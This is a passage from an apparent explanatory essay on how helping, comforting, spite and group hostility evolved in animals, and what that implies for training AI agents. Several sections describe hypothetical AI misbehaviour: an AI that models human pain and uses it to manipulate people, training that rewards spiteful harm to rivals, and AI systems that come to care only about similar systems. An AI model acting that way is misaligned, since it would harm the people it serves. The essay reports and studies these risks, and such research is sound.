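The drugs in the earlier experiments may have affected other receptors, including one for the related hormone vasopressin. Oxytocin can also act through that receptor. Alternatively, voles that grow up without the oxytocin receptor may develop another way of bonding, whereas blocking it in an adult leaves no time to adjust. Berendzen and colleagues found no signs of such compensation in the oxytocin and vasopressin systems but could not rule out subtler changes.

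The experiment shows that a molecule can take part in a social behaviour without being necessary for it. This weakens the argument that bonds in different animals must share an origin because they all involve oxytocin. The experiment doesn't show that animals can bond without inherited circuits, since the mutant voles still had the rest of a prairie vole's brain.

### Comforting

In 2016 James Burkett and colleagues reported that prairie voles comfort each other. They separated two familiar voles and gave one of them mild electric shocks out of the other's sight. When the two were reunited, the unshocked vole groomed its companion more than it did after a harmless separation. Prairie voles did not do this for strangers, and meadow voles did not do it at all. The unshocked vole's stress hormones rose to match its companion's, and blocking the oxytocin receptor in one brain region stopped the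 extra grooming.

Voles groom stressed voles they know but not stressed strangers, which rules out a general reflex to groom any stressed animal. But a vole that shares its companion's distress might groom to calm itself. The evidence that oxytocin is involved comes from a receptor blocker, so it is open to the same doubt as the earlier drug experiments on bonding.

Comforting has also been reported in much more distant species, mostly from observation. In 2010 Orlaith Fraser and Thomas Bugnyar described how 13 captive ravens behaved after 152 fights. Bystanders were more likely to make friendly contact with a victim if the two had a close relationship and if the fight had been intense. The researchers inferred the victim's distress from the fight rather than measuring it directly. Victims also approached bystanders, possibly because company made another attack less likely.

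For a 2014 study, Joshua Plotnik and Frans de Waal watched 26 captive Asian elephants in Thailand. When one elephant became distressed, others often became agitated too, and they touched it with their trunks and called to it more than they did at comparable times without distress. But the researchers could not always tell what had caused the distress, so the other elephants may sometimes have been reacting to the same threat and gathering for safety.

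The largest body of evidence concerns chimpanzees. In 2010 Teresa Romero and colleagues analysed about 3,000 cases in which a bystander made friendly contact with the victim of an attack. Chimpanzees did this most often for relatives and friends, which could reflect concern for the victim or an interest in keeping a valuable ally. A bystander might also be protecting itself, since victims sometimes attack others nearby. Victims at one zoo showed fewer signs of stress after the contact, but a study at another zoo found no calming effect.

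Comforting probably evolved more than once, since ravens, elephants, voles and apes are only distantly related, though it may have developed from the same inherited tendency to share fear. All of these animals form lasting relationships and comfort close companions most. An animal that benefits when its partner is well gains by calming it down, so selection could favour comforting for the same reason it favours feeding a partner. Here too, we don't know how many species lack the behaviour, because researchers have mostly looked for it in animals already known for their intelligence or strong bonds. The meadow vole is a useful negative case, but it is only one species.

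### Rescue in ants and rats

Ants rescue each other without any sign of comforting. In 2009 Elise Nowbahari and colleagues tied an ant down with nylon thread and partly buried it in sand near five of its nestmates. The nestmates dug away the sand, pulled at the trapped ant's legs and bit the thread. They did not do this for an ant from another colony or for a nestmate that the researchers had chilled until it stopped moving.

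Active victims probably release a chemical signal that chilled ones don't. Erik Frank and colleagues found such a signal in 2017 in *Megaponera analis*, an African ant that raids termite nests. Injured ants release substances that cause nestmates to carry them home, where most recover. When the researchers made injured ants return alone, 32% died on the way, so the colony benefits from rescuing them. A rescuer can respond to the smell without knowing that another ant is suffering.

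Rats have to learn how to free a trapped companion, so a fixed reaction is a less likely explanation for this behavior. In 2011 Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal, Jean Decety and Peggy Mason trapped a rat in a narrow tube with a door that only a free rat could open. Of 30 free rats with a trapped cagemate, 23 learned to open the door, compared with 5 of 40 in tests without a trapped companion. Rats also kept opening the door when the other rat came out into a separate compartment.

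The free rats may have wanted company. In 2014 Alan Silberberg and colleagues reported that rats opened the door more readily when they could then reach the other rat. The rats in the original experiment may therefore have released the other rat into a separate compartment partly because they had already learned to open the door when doing so brought them contact. In 2016 Bartal's team found that rats given an anti-anxiety drug still opened the tube to get chocolate but rarely opened it for a trapped rat. This suggests that the free rat's own distress helps drive rescue. But a rat that opens the door to end its own distress is not necessarily acting for the other's sake.

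### Artificial fish that seek company

Machines have turned out to need very little in order to seek company. *Parallel development of social preferences in fish and machines* (McGraw, Lee and Wood, 2023) used simulated fish to repeat an experiment on young zebrafish. Real zebrafish prefer companions coloured like the fish they grew up with, whatever their own colour.

The simulated fish saw through a small camera on their heads and learned to swim by reinforcement learning, with no external reward. A second network was trained to predict what the fish would see after each movement, and the fish received more reward when the prediction was worse, which in effect rewarded curiosity. Four orange fish grew up together in one white virtual cup and four blue fish in another.

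McGraw and colleagues then stopped all learning and gave each fish a choice between an orange shoal and a blue one. On average, the fish spent 85.9% of their time near the familiar colour. All eight preferred it, but five spent more than 90% of their time there and the other three only 55–63%. When the researchers put all eight in one tank, the fish separated by colour.

A reward for surprise led the fish to prefer the familiar. This is probably because other fish were the least predictable things in an otherwise empty cup, so the fish learned to approach objects that looked like their companions. The habit remained when learning was switched off. A fish that had kept learning might well have turned to the new colour, which it could predict less well.

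This result makes it plausible that animals can come to seek company without inheriting a specific drive to do so. But to the artificial fish, companions were only a source of surprise. The fish neither gained nor lost anything from how well their companions did, so the training could not have favoured concern for them.

### Whether empathy depends on being alike

It may be harder for a machine to learn to care about others' welfare than to learn to stay near them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue this in *Human Values Are Contingent*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

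The argument starts with the need of early humans and their ancestors to predict who was a friend and who was about to betray them. Brains are hard to predict, but each of these individuals had one that worked much like everyone else's. Evolution could therefore reuse it to imagine what one would think and feel in another's place. This imagining is not fully separate from a person's own feelings. Someone who sees a rock land on another person's toe winces because imagining the pain produces some of it.

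An AI doesn't start with a humanlike brain that it can reuse in this way. It has no toes and no pain signals, so it can't learn that a stubbed toe hurts by imagining stubbing its own. It has to learn to model people as beings unlike itself. Such a model could predict human pain very accurately even if nothing in the AI resembled pain, and the AI could use those predictions to help people or to manipulate them.

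Yudkowsky and Soares offer this history as a guess and allow that its roots may be older than primates. The zebrafish experiments suggest that they are. Fear spreads between fish, which presumably have no tribal politics, so shared feelings probably came before any elaborate model of other minds. The conclusion about AI can still hold, because the fish that share fear also have similar bodies and brains.

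The argument rules out only one route to empathy. It applies less to AI systems that model each other, because a system could use itself as a template for another built in the same way. Any empathy that arose this way might extend to other AIs but not to humans.

### Agents that judge others by their own rewards

The experiments in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, October 2026) show what the shortcut can do for agents that are alike. The paper distinguishes cognitive empathy (estimating how another is doing) from motivational empathy (caring about it and acting to help). Earlier agents with built-in social preferences did not have to estimate how others were doing because designers gave them the other agents' rewards as numbers, but Mohamed and colleagues withheld those numbers.

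Each agent instead learns to predict its own reward from what it saw, what it did and what it saw next. It then applies the same model to another agent's observations and actions, which gives an estimate of what it would have earned in the other's place. In the simplest version, the agent learns from

own reward + α × (average estimated outcome of the others),

where α is the weight that the designers put on others.

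In a game called *Escape Room*, five agents can each pull a lever, stand at a door or stay put. Pulling the lever loses an agent 1 point. If at least three pull it together, the door opens and everyone standing there gains 10. The best total is therefore 2 × 10 − 3 = 17. Suppose that two agents are pulling, two are at the door and the fifth has to decide. If it pulls, it loses 1 and the other four gain 20 between them, or 5 on average. Counting only that step, pulling pays when

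5α > 1,

so any weight above 0.2 is enough. Ordinary learners have a weight of zero and never learned to pull. Agents that used their own estimates reached the best total, as did agents that received the true rewards.

The estimates worked because the agents had the same reward function. An agent that had walked through the open door and received a reward of 10 could recognise the door's value to another agent. The designers also centred each observation on the agent making it, so that one agent's model would fit another's point of view. During training, they gave each agent the others' observations and actions.

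Sharing a reward function made the agents' estimates accurate, but it did not make the agents use them kindly. The researchers supplied the kindness by choosing the rule for acting on an estimate. They tried three rules: one valued the others' average outcome, one set a fixed balance between an agent's own outcome and the others', and one penalised inequality in either direction.

In *Cleanup*, the river-cleaning game, agents with the benevolent rule and access to true rewards harvested the most apples, about 1,530 among the five of them, but the poorest agent got none and the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. Inequality-averse agents that relied on their own estimates of rewards harvested about 12% less, but each did about a fifth of the cleaning and ate about a fifth of the apples.

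This fairer result also depended on having each agent estimate how much it could expect to earn in the future if it were in the other's position. Without that estimate, an agent that has just been cleaning looks poor, even though apples are about to grow for it. When agents could see only part of the map, they misjudged the others' situations, and cooperation among the inequality-averse agents collapsed. The benevolent rule held up better when the researchers used it to adjust how strongly training reinforced each action, instead of adding it to the reward.

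In a third game, *Commons Harvest*, knowing how others are doing can also lead to harm. Agents must leave some apples uneaten so that more will grow, and they can fire a beam that takes 50 points from its target. Agents with the benevolent rule and their own estimates of others' rewards learned restraint and earned about twice as much as ordinary learners. But an agent that dislikes being behind has a reason to shoot whoever is ahead. With access to others' true rewards, inequality-averse agents almost stopped harvesting or fired at each other, and the group's average total fell to −1,935.

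Mohamed and colleagues also tested a version of *Cleanup* in which two of the five agents valued each apple at 2 instead of 1. The others could not know this, since they judged every apple by its value to themselves. The agents kept cooperating, and the poorest agent still did better than when agents received the true rewards. But the agents that valued apples more did not get a larger share of them, whichever method the researchers used.

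That difference was small because all five agents still wanted apples. Mohamed and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can't use a model of its own reward to assess agents whose rewards come from different events. People and most AI systems differ in this way, as the stubbed toe example illustrates. The researchers suggest that an agent could start from its own model and correct it by watching what others do. This might give it a better estimate of what people want, but designers would still have to give it a reason to act on that estimate for people's benefit, or training would have to favour one.

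## Spite and hostility to outsiders

Natural selection has also repeatedly produced dispositions to harm others. Bacteria poison their neighbours, wasp larvae kill their brothers, and ants, mongooses and chimpanzees kill members of other groups. These dispositions belong on a list of convergent traits alongside helping, sharing and comforting, because leaving them out would wrongly suggest that social evolution tends towards kindness.

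Spite, which means harming another in a way that also harms oneself, is the hardest kind of harm to explain. A thief gains by harming others, but a spiteful act seems to leave both parties worse off, so selection should remove the behavior. Spite may still evolve if success depends on doing better than rivals rather than on doing well, or if the harm frees resources for the actor's relatives.

### Success relative to rivals

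Suppose that N individuals compete, and that each one's success is its own score minus the average score of its N − 1 rivals. An act costs the actor c and takes d from one rival. The actor's score falls by c, but the rivals' average falls by d/(N − 1), so the act pays when

d/(N − 1) > c.

Suppose an actor loses c to take d from one rival. If c = 1, this gives the actor an advantage over the average rival only if d exceeds 1 when there are two competitors, including the actor, and 10 when there are eleven. The threshold rises because the actor bears the whole loss, while every bystander shares the benefit of a weakened rival. In a very large population, harming one rival almost never gives the actor an advantage. An act that takes d from every rival, such as fouling a shared food supply, lowers their average by the full d, so it gives the actor an advantage whenever d is more than c, however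 many rivals there are.

Generosity also sets a player back more when success is relative. If two players of the donation game compete for the higher score, a player who gives loses 1 point and its rival gains 3, so the giver falls 4 points behind.

*Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite* (Patel, West and Biernaskie, 2020) derives the same condition from Hamilton's rule but argues that such harm is selfish, not spiteful. When there is room for only a limited number of offspring, weakening a rival leaves more room for the actor's own, and the actor benefits overall once that gain is counted. Male fig wasps, which fight over females inside a fig, fit this account because they fight much harder when the fig contains fewer males.

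In their model, true spite evolves only if actors direct harm at individuals less genetically similar to them than the bystanders who benefit. Let Q₁ be the probability that a victim shares the actor's gene and Q₂ the probability that a bystander does. The actor's relatedness to its victims is then

(Q₁ − Q₂)/(1 − Q₂).

With Q₁ = 0.25 and Q₂ = 0.5, relatedness is −0.5, so selection favors harm if the victim loses more than twice as much as the actor. If the actor harms others at random, Q₁ equals Q₂, so relatedness is zero and spite cannot evolve.

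### Bacteria that die to poison their rivals

Bacteriocins, toxins that bacteria use to kill competing bacteria, come close to this description. *Bacterial weaponry and the ecological factors of competitive success* (Gee and Sharp, 2026) describes a group called colicins, which kill the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. A cell that makes colicins cannot secrete them, so it releases them by bursting, which kills it. The toxin's gene sits next to a gene for immunity. The cell's clones also carry the immunity gene and survive, while closely related strains without it die.

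*Social evolution in micro-organisms and a Trojan horse approach* calls this spite, because the toxin harms both the producer and its victims and frees resources for the producer's relatives. *Implications of proteome allocation constraints for understanding interbacterial antagonism* calls the same self-destruction altruistic. They agree about who dies and who benefits, and differ only in which effect they emphasise.

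Either way, the theory predicts that toxin production should peak when a host contains a moderate mix of strains, as *The adaptive evolution of virulence* explains. If nearly all the bacteria are clones, there are few competitors to kill, and if very few are clones, hardly any relatives benefit from the killing. In the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, strains do harm each other most at intermediate genetic distances, but *Antagonistic interactions peak at intermediate genetic distance* attributes this more to ecological differences between strains than to kin selection.

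*The Competitive Edge* reports bacteriocins in nearly all major groups of bacteria and in some archaea, another domain of single-celled life. They range from small peptides to large proteins, so they probably had several origins. Not all bacterial weapons involve sacrifice. About a quarter of the species in one large division of bacteria have genes for a molecular harpoon that injects toxins into neighbouring cells. Gee and Sharp note that firing it probably reduces the cell's own fitness little, if at all, so this harm looks selfish.

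### Wasp soldiers that kill their brothers

The wasp *Copidosoma floridanum* usually lays one male and one female egg inside a moth's egg. Each wasp egg divides into a thousand or more clones, which feed inside the growing caterpillar. Some larvae become sterile soldiers that attack competing parasites, and female soldiers also kill most of their brothers.

*Spiteful Soldiers and Sex Ratio Conflict in Polyembryonic Parasitoid Wasps* (Gardner, Hardy and colleagues, 2007) models this as a conflict over the number of males. A soldier's sisters are her clones, while her brothers share fewer of her genes. A few males can fertilise many females, so surplus brothers eat food that could feed her sisters. The soldier gives up reproduction to harm her brothers, which makes her behaviour spiteful. Gardner and colleagues accept that this label is partly a choice of words, since she also helps her sisters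 and could be called altruistic.

The killing may even benefit the males' own genes. *Mass killing by female soldier larvae is adaptive* (Otsuki, Uka and colleagues, 2019) found that males made up only about 2–6% of the adults emerging from laboratory-reared mixed broods. In the paper's model, each dead male makes room for another female, who can mate with one of his surviving clones. Killing 94–98% of the males is then best for both sexes, much as the death of some cells can benefit the body.

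That conclusion depends on males almost never mating after they leave the caterpillar. If they often mate elsewhere, brothers do better with more males than is best for their sisters, and the killing harms the brothers. The dispute over spite therefore depends partly on where males mate.

Experiments on whom the soldiers attack also conflict. In 2004, researchers found that soldiers attacked less closely related larvae more often, as the theory of spite predicts. Dunn, Dunn and colleagues (2014), in *Higher aggression towards closer relatives by soldier larvae in a polyembryonic wasp*, found that soldiers of both sexes were more likely to bite closer relatives. In each of 244 trials, they put a soldier with developing embryos of the opposite sex for an hour. But they used large soldiers that emerge late and mainly attack other species, so the result may be a side effect of how these soldiers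 recognise those enemies.

Sterile soldiers are a striking case, but they add little to a count of origins because they may have evolved only once. According to *Long-read genome assembly of the Japanese parasitic wasp Copidosoma floridanum*, the ability to produce many clones from one egg evolved separately in four wasp families. Soldiers occur in only some members of one of these families.

### Lethal fights between groups

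Animals that cooperate within a group often fight other groups, and in some species these fights are a major cause of death. Morris-Drake, Kennedy and colleagues (2022), in *Variation between species, populations, groups and individuals in the fitness consequences*, report that such fights caused 17% of adult deaths in one population of chimpanzees and 10% in banded mongooses, small African carnivores that breed cooperatively. *Collective self-assessment in banded mongoose intergroup contests* reports that these fights also cause 20% of infant mongoose deaths with a known cause. Among mammals, only chimpanzees, wolves, lions and some human societies have comparable death rates from fights between groups.

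De Dreu and Triki (2022), in *Intergroup conflict*, note that wars between colonies of ants or bees can kill tens of thousands. Argentine ants form huge supercolonies, and workers from different supercolonies attack each other where their borders meet. *The Effect of Diet on Colony Recognition and Cuticular Hydrocarbon Profiles* reports that workers become more aggressive after fighting outsiders.

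Whether fights turn deadly seems to depend on what the attackers can gain and how much they risk. Killing is more likely when one side greatly outnumbers the other. Such imbalances are common among chimpanzees, which split into small parties to feed, so a large party can catch a lone neighbour. Patchy food, such as ripe fruit, is also more worth fighting over than food spread thinly. Green woodhoopoes, African birds that live in groups, settle nearly all their contests by calls and displays. Morris-Drake and colleagues warn that biologists often think of such explanations only after seeing which species fight.

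There is good evidence that killing outsiders can benefit the killers. *Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression* (Wood, Watts and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Ngogo chimpanzees of Uganda killed 21 members of neighbouring groups between 1998 and 2008 and then enlarged their territory by 22%. Births rose from 15 in the three years before the expansion to 37 in the three years after, and an infant's risk of dying before age three fell from 41% to 8%. Fruit was no more plentiful within the territory afterwards, so good harvests are a less likely explanation. This was one expansion by one group, but it suggests that the killing was selfish rather than spiteful.

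The same chimpanzees later turned on each other. According to UT Austin's *First Clearly Documented Split in World’s Largest Known Chimpanzee Community* (2026), two clusters began to avoid each other in 2015 and had become separate groups by 2018. At the split, one group had 83 members and the other had 107. From then until 2024, the smaller group killed seven adult males and 17 infants from the larger one. Prothom Alo's *Scientists stunned as chimpanzees turn on friends in killing spree* (2026) puts the toll at 28 after further killings. Years of living in the same community did not prevent the killings once the groups had separated.

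Bonobos show that group life doesn't have to lead to such violence. Bonobos, which are as closely related to humans as chimpanzees are, often groom and share food with members of other groups, especially when food is plentiful. In *A lethal incident during an intergroup encounter in bonobos* (2026), Gareta García, Fornof and colleagues describe the first documented bonobo infant death to follow an attack between groups. At least five bonobos attacked a mother, and members of their group then carried off her baby, which died the next day. Nobody saw the attackers target the baby, and the female who carried it longest seemed to be caring for it.

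Conflict can also continue because those who start it avoid most of the harm. Female banded mongooses lead their groups into fights and mate with rival males during the confusion, while the males of their own group suffer most of the injuries and deaths. *Exploitative leaders incite intergroup warfare in a social mammal* (2020) concludes that shielding leaders from harm in this way makes the violence worse.

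### Generosity within groups and hostility between them

Fighting for one's group can be a form of generosity. Suppose a group of 20 will win 30 points per member if it defeats its neighbours, and each additional fighter raises its chance of winning by 2 percentage points. A member who fights gains 0.6 points on average but loses 1 through the risk of injury, while the other 19 members gain 11.4 between them. Fighting is therefore a social dilemma within the group. Selfish members would not fight, so their group would lose to one whose members make sacrifices for each other.

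In 2007 the economists Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles simulated how generosity within a group and hostility to outsiders might evolve together. Members of each group were either generous or selfish towards each other, and either tolerant or hostile towards outsiders. Generous members did worse than selfish ones in the same group, and hostile members missed the benefits of peaceful exchange with other groups. But groups with many members who were both generous and hostile tended to win wars and take the losers' territory, so the two traits could spread together. The simulated populations usually settled into either this warlike state or a peaceful one whose members were mostly selfish and tolerant.

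The model depends on frequent, deadly wars, and anthropologists disagree about how common such wars were in prehistory. In 2013 Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg examined records of killings in 21 mobile forager societies and found that lone individuals had committed more than half of the killings.

Critics also question whether the two dispositions depend on each other. De Dreu and Triki treat concern for one's own group and dislike of outsiders as separate motives. Either could lead an individual to fight, and so could the prospect of loot or status. In a 2008 experiment by Nir Halevy and colleagues, people could spend money to help their own group, with or without harming another group. Most of the money they spent went to help that did not harm the other group.

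The animal evidence for a link is also mixed. Green woodhoopoes, dwarf mongooses and mountain gorillas are friendlier to their group-mates after meeting a rival group, but banded mongooses, whose fights between groups are far deadlier than those of woodhoopoes, become less friendly.

### Which training methods reward harm

Researchers training artificial agents choose how to score them, and the choice determines whether harming a rival can pay. Here c and d are the points that the agent and its rival lose:

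| How training scores an agent | When harming a rival pays |
|---|---|
| Against a fixed standard | Only if it brings the agent more points than it costs |
| By its lead over one opponent | When d > c |
| By its lead over the average of N − 1 rivals | When d > (N − 1)c |
| By rank | When it moves the agent up a place |
| By its team's lead over another team | When d > c, for opponents only |

Self-play in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, is the case with N = 2. Selection by rank can favor spite even in tournaments with many entrants, where the larger number would otherwise protect against it. An agent with 10 points can give up 1 to make a rival with 11 lose 3, which puts it ahead of that rival by 9 to 8 however many others are competing.

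Contests between teams reward agents both for helping teammates and for harming opponents. If an agent's reward is its team's total minus the other team's, giving a teammate 3 at a cost of 1 raises the reward by 2, and so does making an opponent lose 3 at the same cost. This resembles the combination of altruism within the group and hostility to outsiders in Choi and Bowles's model, but here the designers decide who counts as an outsider.

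A fixed standard removes the reward for merely leaving others worse off, but it still rewards harm that benefits the agent. In 2017 Joel Leibo and colleagues trained pairs of agents to collect apples, rewarding each agent only for its own. An agent could fire a beam that briefly removed the other from the game. Firing earned no points, but agents learned to do it often when apples were scarce, because it left more for them, and rarely when apples were plentiful. This is the selfish harm that Patel and colleagues describe, and making resources less scarce reduces it.

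Comparing scores is harmless when the competitors can't affect each other. Some methods for training language models reward an answer for being better than the model's other answers to the same request. The model writes each answer separately, so it cannot raise one answer's reward by sabotaging another.

Language models can also favour text written by language models over text written by people, even without any training in contests. In 2025 Walter Laurito and colleagues asked models to choose between products, academic papers and films, using descriptions written by people or by language models. The models tended to choose the items described by a language model. A preference for a familiar style could explain this. The result is not evidence of spite, because the models gave up nothing to disadvantage the human writers.

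### How an AI system could become spiteful

*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with preventing extreme suffering, defines a system as spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it wants to frustrate others' preferences for its own sake. An agent that harms opponents in a contest may not meet this definition, because it may be doing only what the contest rewards. A bacterium that bursts to poison its neighbours doesn't meet it either, because it has no such motive. A vengeful person may meet it even if revenge turns out to benefit them.

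*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* suggests that training might select for a desire to harm others where harming them is rewarded, because that desire is a simple motive that leads to high scores. To test for it, researchers could take an agent trained in contests, switch off learning, and move it to a task scored against a fixed standard. They could then let it give up some of its own score to harm a bystander. If it did, the behaviour would have persisted after it stopped being rewarded, but researchers would still need to vary the situation to tell whether it came from a motive or a habit.

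Spite might also be useful as a commitment. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. A player who cares only about its own payoff should accept any positive offer, so proposers can offer it very little. A player known to reject unfair offers will get better ones. *Stochastic ultimatum game* (2026) notes that spite may help sustain fairness in this way.

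Relative scoring gives players a reason to reject low offers even without a reputation. A player offered a share x gives up x by refusing and costs the proposer 1 − x. Among N competitors, refusing pays when (1 − x)/(N − 1) is more than x, or

x < 1/N.

With two competitors, a player should refuse anything less than half. With eleven, it should refuse only offers below one eleventh.

The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks that training AI systems to be less spiteful is somewhat more likely to help than to harm, but warns that other AI systems might offer worse deals to a system they expect to accept any offer. A system could avoid this by refusing unfair offers as a policy, without wanting the other side to suffer.

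## Why selection might produce concern for others and not only cooperative behaviour

Helping, like refusing unfair offers, can be calculated. An agent that correctly worked out when helping was in its own interest would behave much like one that cared about others, so it isn't obvious why selection would produce agents that care.

Economists study this question by letting preferences evolve instead of actions, an approach Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced in 1992. Individuals inherit preferences and act on them, but they reproduce according to the material payoffs that result. Someone may enjoy giving, for example, but the enjoyment doesn't add to their number of offspring. Alger (2023) points out in *Evolutionarily stable preferences* that a preference can guide behaviour even in completely new situations, which a fixed strategy for each familiar situation can't do. This helps explain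 why selection would produce preferences, but not why they would include concern for others, since a preference for one's own success would work in new situations too.

### Preferences that others can see

A visible preference can benefit its holder by changing how others act. In the one-shot donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, suppose some players get a satisfaction worth more than 1 point from giving to a partner who also gives, and the rest are selfish. If players can see each other's preferences, these conditional givers will keep their points when they meet a selfish player, because they know that player will do the same. Two conditional givers can both give and earn 2 points each. If they do, and pairs form at random, conditional givers average 2x points, where x is their share of the population, while selfish players earn 0, so the conditional givers' preference spreads.

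If preferences are hidden, conditional givers have to treat everyone alike, so those who give earn 1 less than selfish players, as in the original game. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) proved general versions of both results in *Evolution of Preferences*. When players can observe each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient, which in this game means that both give. When they can't, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium, and the only one here is for both to keep.

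Even an occasional clear view of a partner's preferences can help. If two conditional givers recognise each other with certainty in a fraction p of their meetings, and give only then, they average 2px, which is more than selfish players earn, however small p is. But Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, showed that if players' signals about preferences are almost uninformative, equilibria like mutual keeping stay stable no matter how often players receive those signals.

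The preference that spreads in this example is narrower than kindness. A player who cared enough about others to give to everyone would still earn less than selfish players, even if every player could see that concern. Selfish players would still keep, because keeping is their best choice whatever their partner does.

Concern for another player can benefit the one who has it when the other can see it and each player's best action depends on the other's. In a model that Alger describes, two players choose efforts x and y, and the first player's payoff is (10 + ky)x − x². The number k is negative if they compete, as when they fish in the same lake, and positive if each one's work makes the other's more productive. Each player also puts some weight on the other's payoff, and both can see these weights. The stable weight is k/(2 − k) when players are paired at random.

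| | Fishing in one lake (k = −½) | Teamwork (k = ½) |
|---|---|---|
| Stable weight on the other's payoff | −0.2 | 0.33 |
| Payoff to each if everyone is selfish | 16 | 44.4 |
| Payoff to each at the stable weight | 15.6 | 46.9 |

A fisher known to be spiteful will fish hard, so a partner does best to fish a little less. A teammate known to care will work hard, which makes extra work more rewarding for the partner. With a selfish partner, a teammate who counts the partner's payoff at one third of their own earns 44.6, slightly more than the 44.4 that two selfish teammates each earn. When dispositions are visible, selection can therefore favour either concern or spite, depending on how the players' efforts interact.

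### Feelings that are hard to fake

A selfish player would gain by pretending to care, so these results depend on signs of concern that are hard to fake. Frank (1987) argued in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* that sincere emotion provides them. A blush can expose a lie, but being known as someone who blushes can be a great advantage where people need to trust each other.

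Prospect magazine recounts two of Frank's examples. In one, two friends want to open a restaurant, but the cook could exaggerate the cost of food and the bookkeeper could falsify the accounts. If each can tell that the other would feel too guilty to cheat, they can go into business. In the other, a farmer wants to keep a neighbour's cattle out of the wheat, but a lawsuit would cost more than the damage. If the farmer is known to have a temper and would sue anyway, the neighbour may keep the cattle out and no lawsuit may be needed. So the argument explains anger as well as sympathy.

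The donation game shows how reliable the signs have to be. Suppose that sincere players show a friendly sign with probability t and give to anyone who shows it, while selfish players show it with probability f and never give. If a share x of players are sincere, sincerity pays when

xb(t − f) > c[xt + (1 − x)f].

The left side is the extra help that sincere players attract, and the right side is what they lose by giving. Concern is harder to establish when it is rare. With b = 3 and c = 1, the sign must be more than twice as common among sincere players as among other players if sincere players are half the population, and more than six times as common if they are a tenth.

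Friendly words are poor evidence that an AI system cares about others, because a selfish system can produce them just as easily. People could in principle inspect the system's internal workings, which would be harder to fake if people could reliably recognise concern in them. But this inspection would lead training to favour concern only if the system's reward depended on the results.

### Hidden preferences and assortment

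A preference that others can't observe can still spread if those who have it tend to meet each other. In *Homo Moralis*, Alger and Weibull (2012) measure this tendency by σ, the probability that a player with the preference meets another player who has it, minus the probability that a player without the preference meets one who has it. σ is 0 when pairing is random and 1 when players meet only their own type.

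Let π(x, y) be the payoff from playing x against a partner who plays y. Alger and Weibull proved that, under fairly general conditions, selection favours players who maximise

(1 − κ)π(x, y) + κπ(x, x), with κ = σ.

The first term contains the player's actual payoff. The second contains what the player would earn if the partner acted the same way. Considering this hypothetical payoff resembles Immanuel Kant's principle of acting only on rules that one could want everyone to follow. Alger and Weibull call such a player *Homo moralis* and call κ the degree of morality. A player with κ = 0 is purely selfish.

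In the donation game, let x and y be the two players' probabilities of giving. Then π(x, y) = by − cx and π(x, x) = (b − c)x, so *Homo moralis* maximises

(1 − κ)by + (κb − c)x.

Only the second part depends on the player's own choice, so the player gives when

κb > c.

This is Hamilton's rule with κ in place of r. Between siblings, σ equals relatedness, so the two rules give the same results for full and half-siblings.

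These preferences resist invasion because they already lead their holders to do what would be best for a rare mutant. A mutant that plays z meets another mutant with probability σ and otherwise meets an ordinary member of the population, who plays x. Its average payoff is therefore (1 − σ)π(z, x) + σπ(z, z). *Homo moralis* with κ = σ maximises this same expression by playing x, so no mutant can do better by playing something else.

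People who learn their values can also be assorted. If siblings each copy a parent's values with probability ρ, and otherwise copy a random adult's, σ between them is ρ²/2. With ρ = 0.8, σ is 0.32, just too low for giving in the running example. Alger and Weibull also consider graduates who learned their business values at school. If a fraction of them go into business with a schoolmate and the rest with a random graduate, σ equals that fraction.

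Selection can produce a different degree of morality in each kind of interaction. As Alger and Weibull note, the same person may be highly moral with family and quite selfish in an anonymous market. The result is therefore weaker evidence that selection produces a general disposition to treat others well.

### Morality without concern for others

*Homo moralis* doesn't care about the partner's actual payoff, whereas an altruist maximises π(x, y) + απ(y, x), where α is the weight on the partner's payoff. In the donation game an altruist gives when αb > c, so if α = κ the two act identically and selection in that game alone can't favour one over the other.

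Altruists and *Homo moralis* behave differently in a stag hunt that pays 4 each for a shared stag, 3 for hares and 1 for hunting the stag alone. If the partner is sure to hunt hares, an altruist will hunt hares too, because hunting the stag would help nobody. *Homo moralis* with κ above 2/3 will hunt the stag anyway, because both players would do best if both hunted it. Alger shows that in games of this kind, *Homo moralis* with κ = σ resists invasion, whereas altruists with the same weight may not. A population of altruists can get stuck hunting the stag only some of the time, and mutants who always hunt it then do better.

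Acting on principle can even leave the partner worse off than selfishness would. Alger and Weibull give an example from the economist Ariel Rubinstein, which can be pictured as two people deciding who leads. A leader with a follower gets 2 and the follower gets 1. If both lead they get, say, 0.2 each, and if both follow they get nothing. A selfish visitor to a country where everyone leads will follow, which gives the local partner 2. A visitor with κ = 1 chooses what would be best if both did the same, which means leading about 54% of the time and gives the local partner an average of about 1.04.

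Alger says experiments on people can distinguish the two motives. An altruist becomes happier on learning that the partner is better off, while *Homo moralis* is indifferent to the news. The strongest general result for hidden preferences therefore explains why selection might favour a kind of morality, but that morality need not include concern for others.

### Caring only about one's own kind

Alger and Weibull's model takes the pattern of meetings as given. In *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*, Wang and Wu (2023) let players leave a partner whenever they and someone else could both do better together. Players who care only about the pair's total payoff can then do badly, because they may accept an unfair share of it.

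Wang and Wu find that two kinds of preference can succeed when preferences are visible. Players with the first kind maximise the pair's total payoff and, among outcomes with equal totals, prefer the one that gives them the most. Players with the second kind value only their dealings with their own type, and in those they maximise the pair's total payoff. Wang and Wu call the second kind "parochial" and describe it as selfishness at the level of the group.

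Only the parochial preference keeps its advantage when preferences are hidden. A player who leaves a bad partner might end up with an impostor who breaks the agreement, and that risk can deter players who also want a good payoff for themselves from leaving. Parochial players get nothing they value from any other type, so an impostor is no worse for them than the partner they left, and they still have a reason to look for their own kind.

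The model assumes that people can freely find and change partners, which is rarely true. But it describes one way that concern for others could evolve and extend only to a sharply limited group. If AI systems came to care about others under such conditions, they might care about similar systems but not people.

### Letting evolution write the reward

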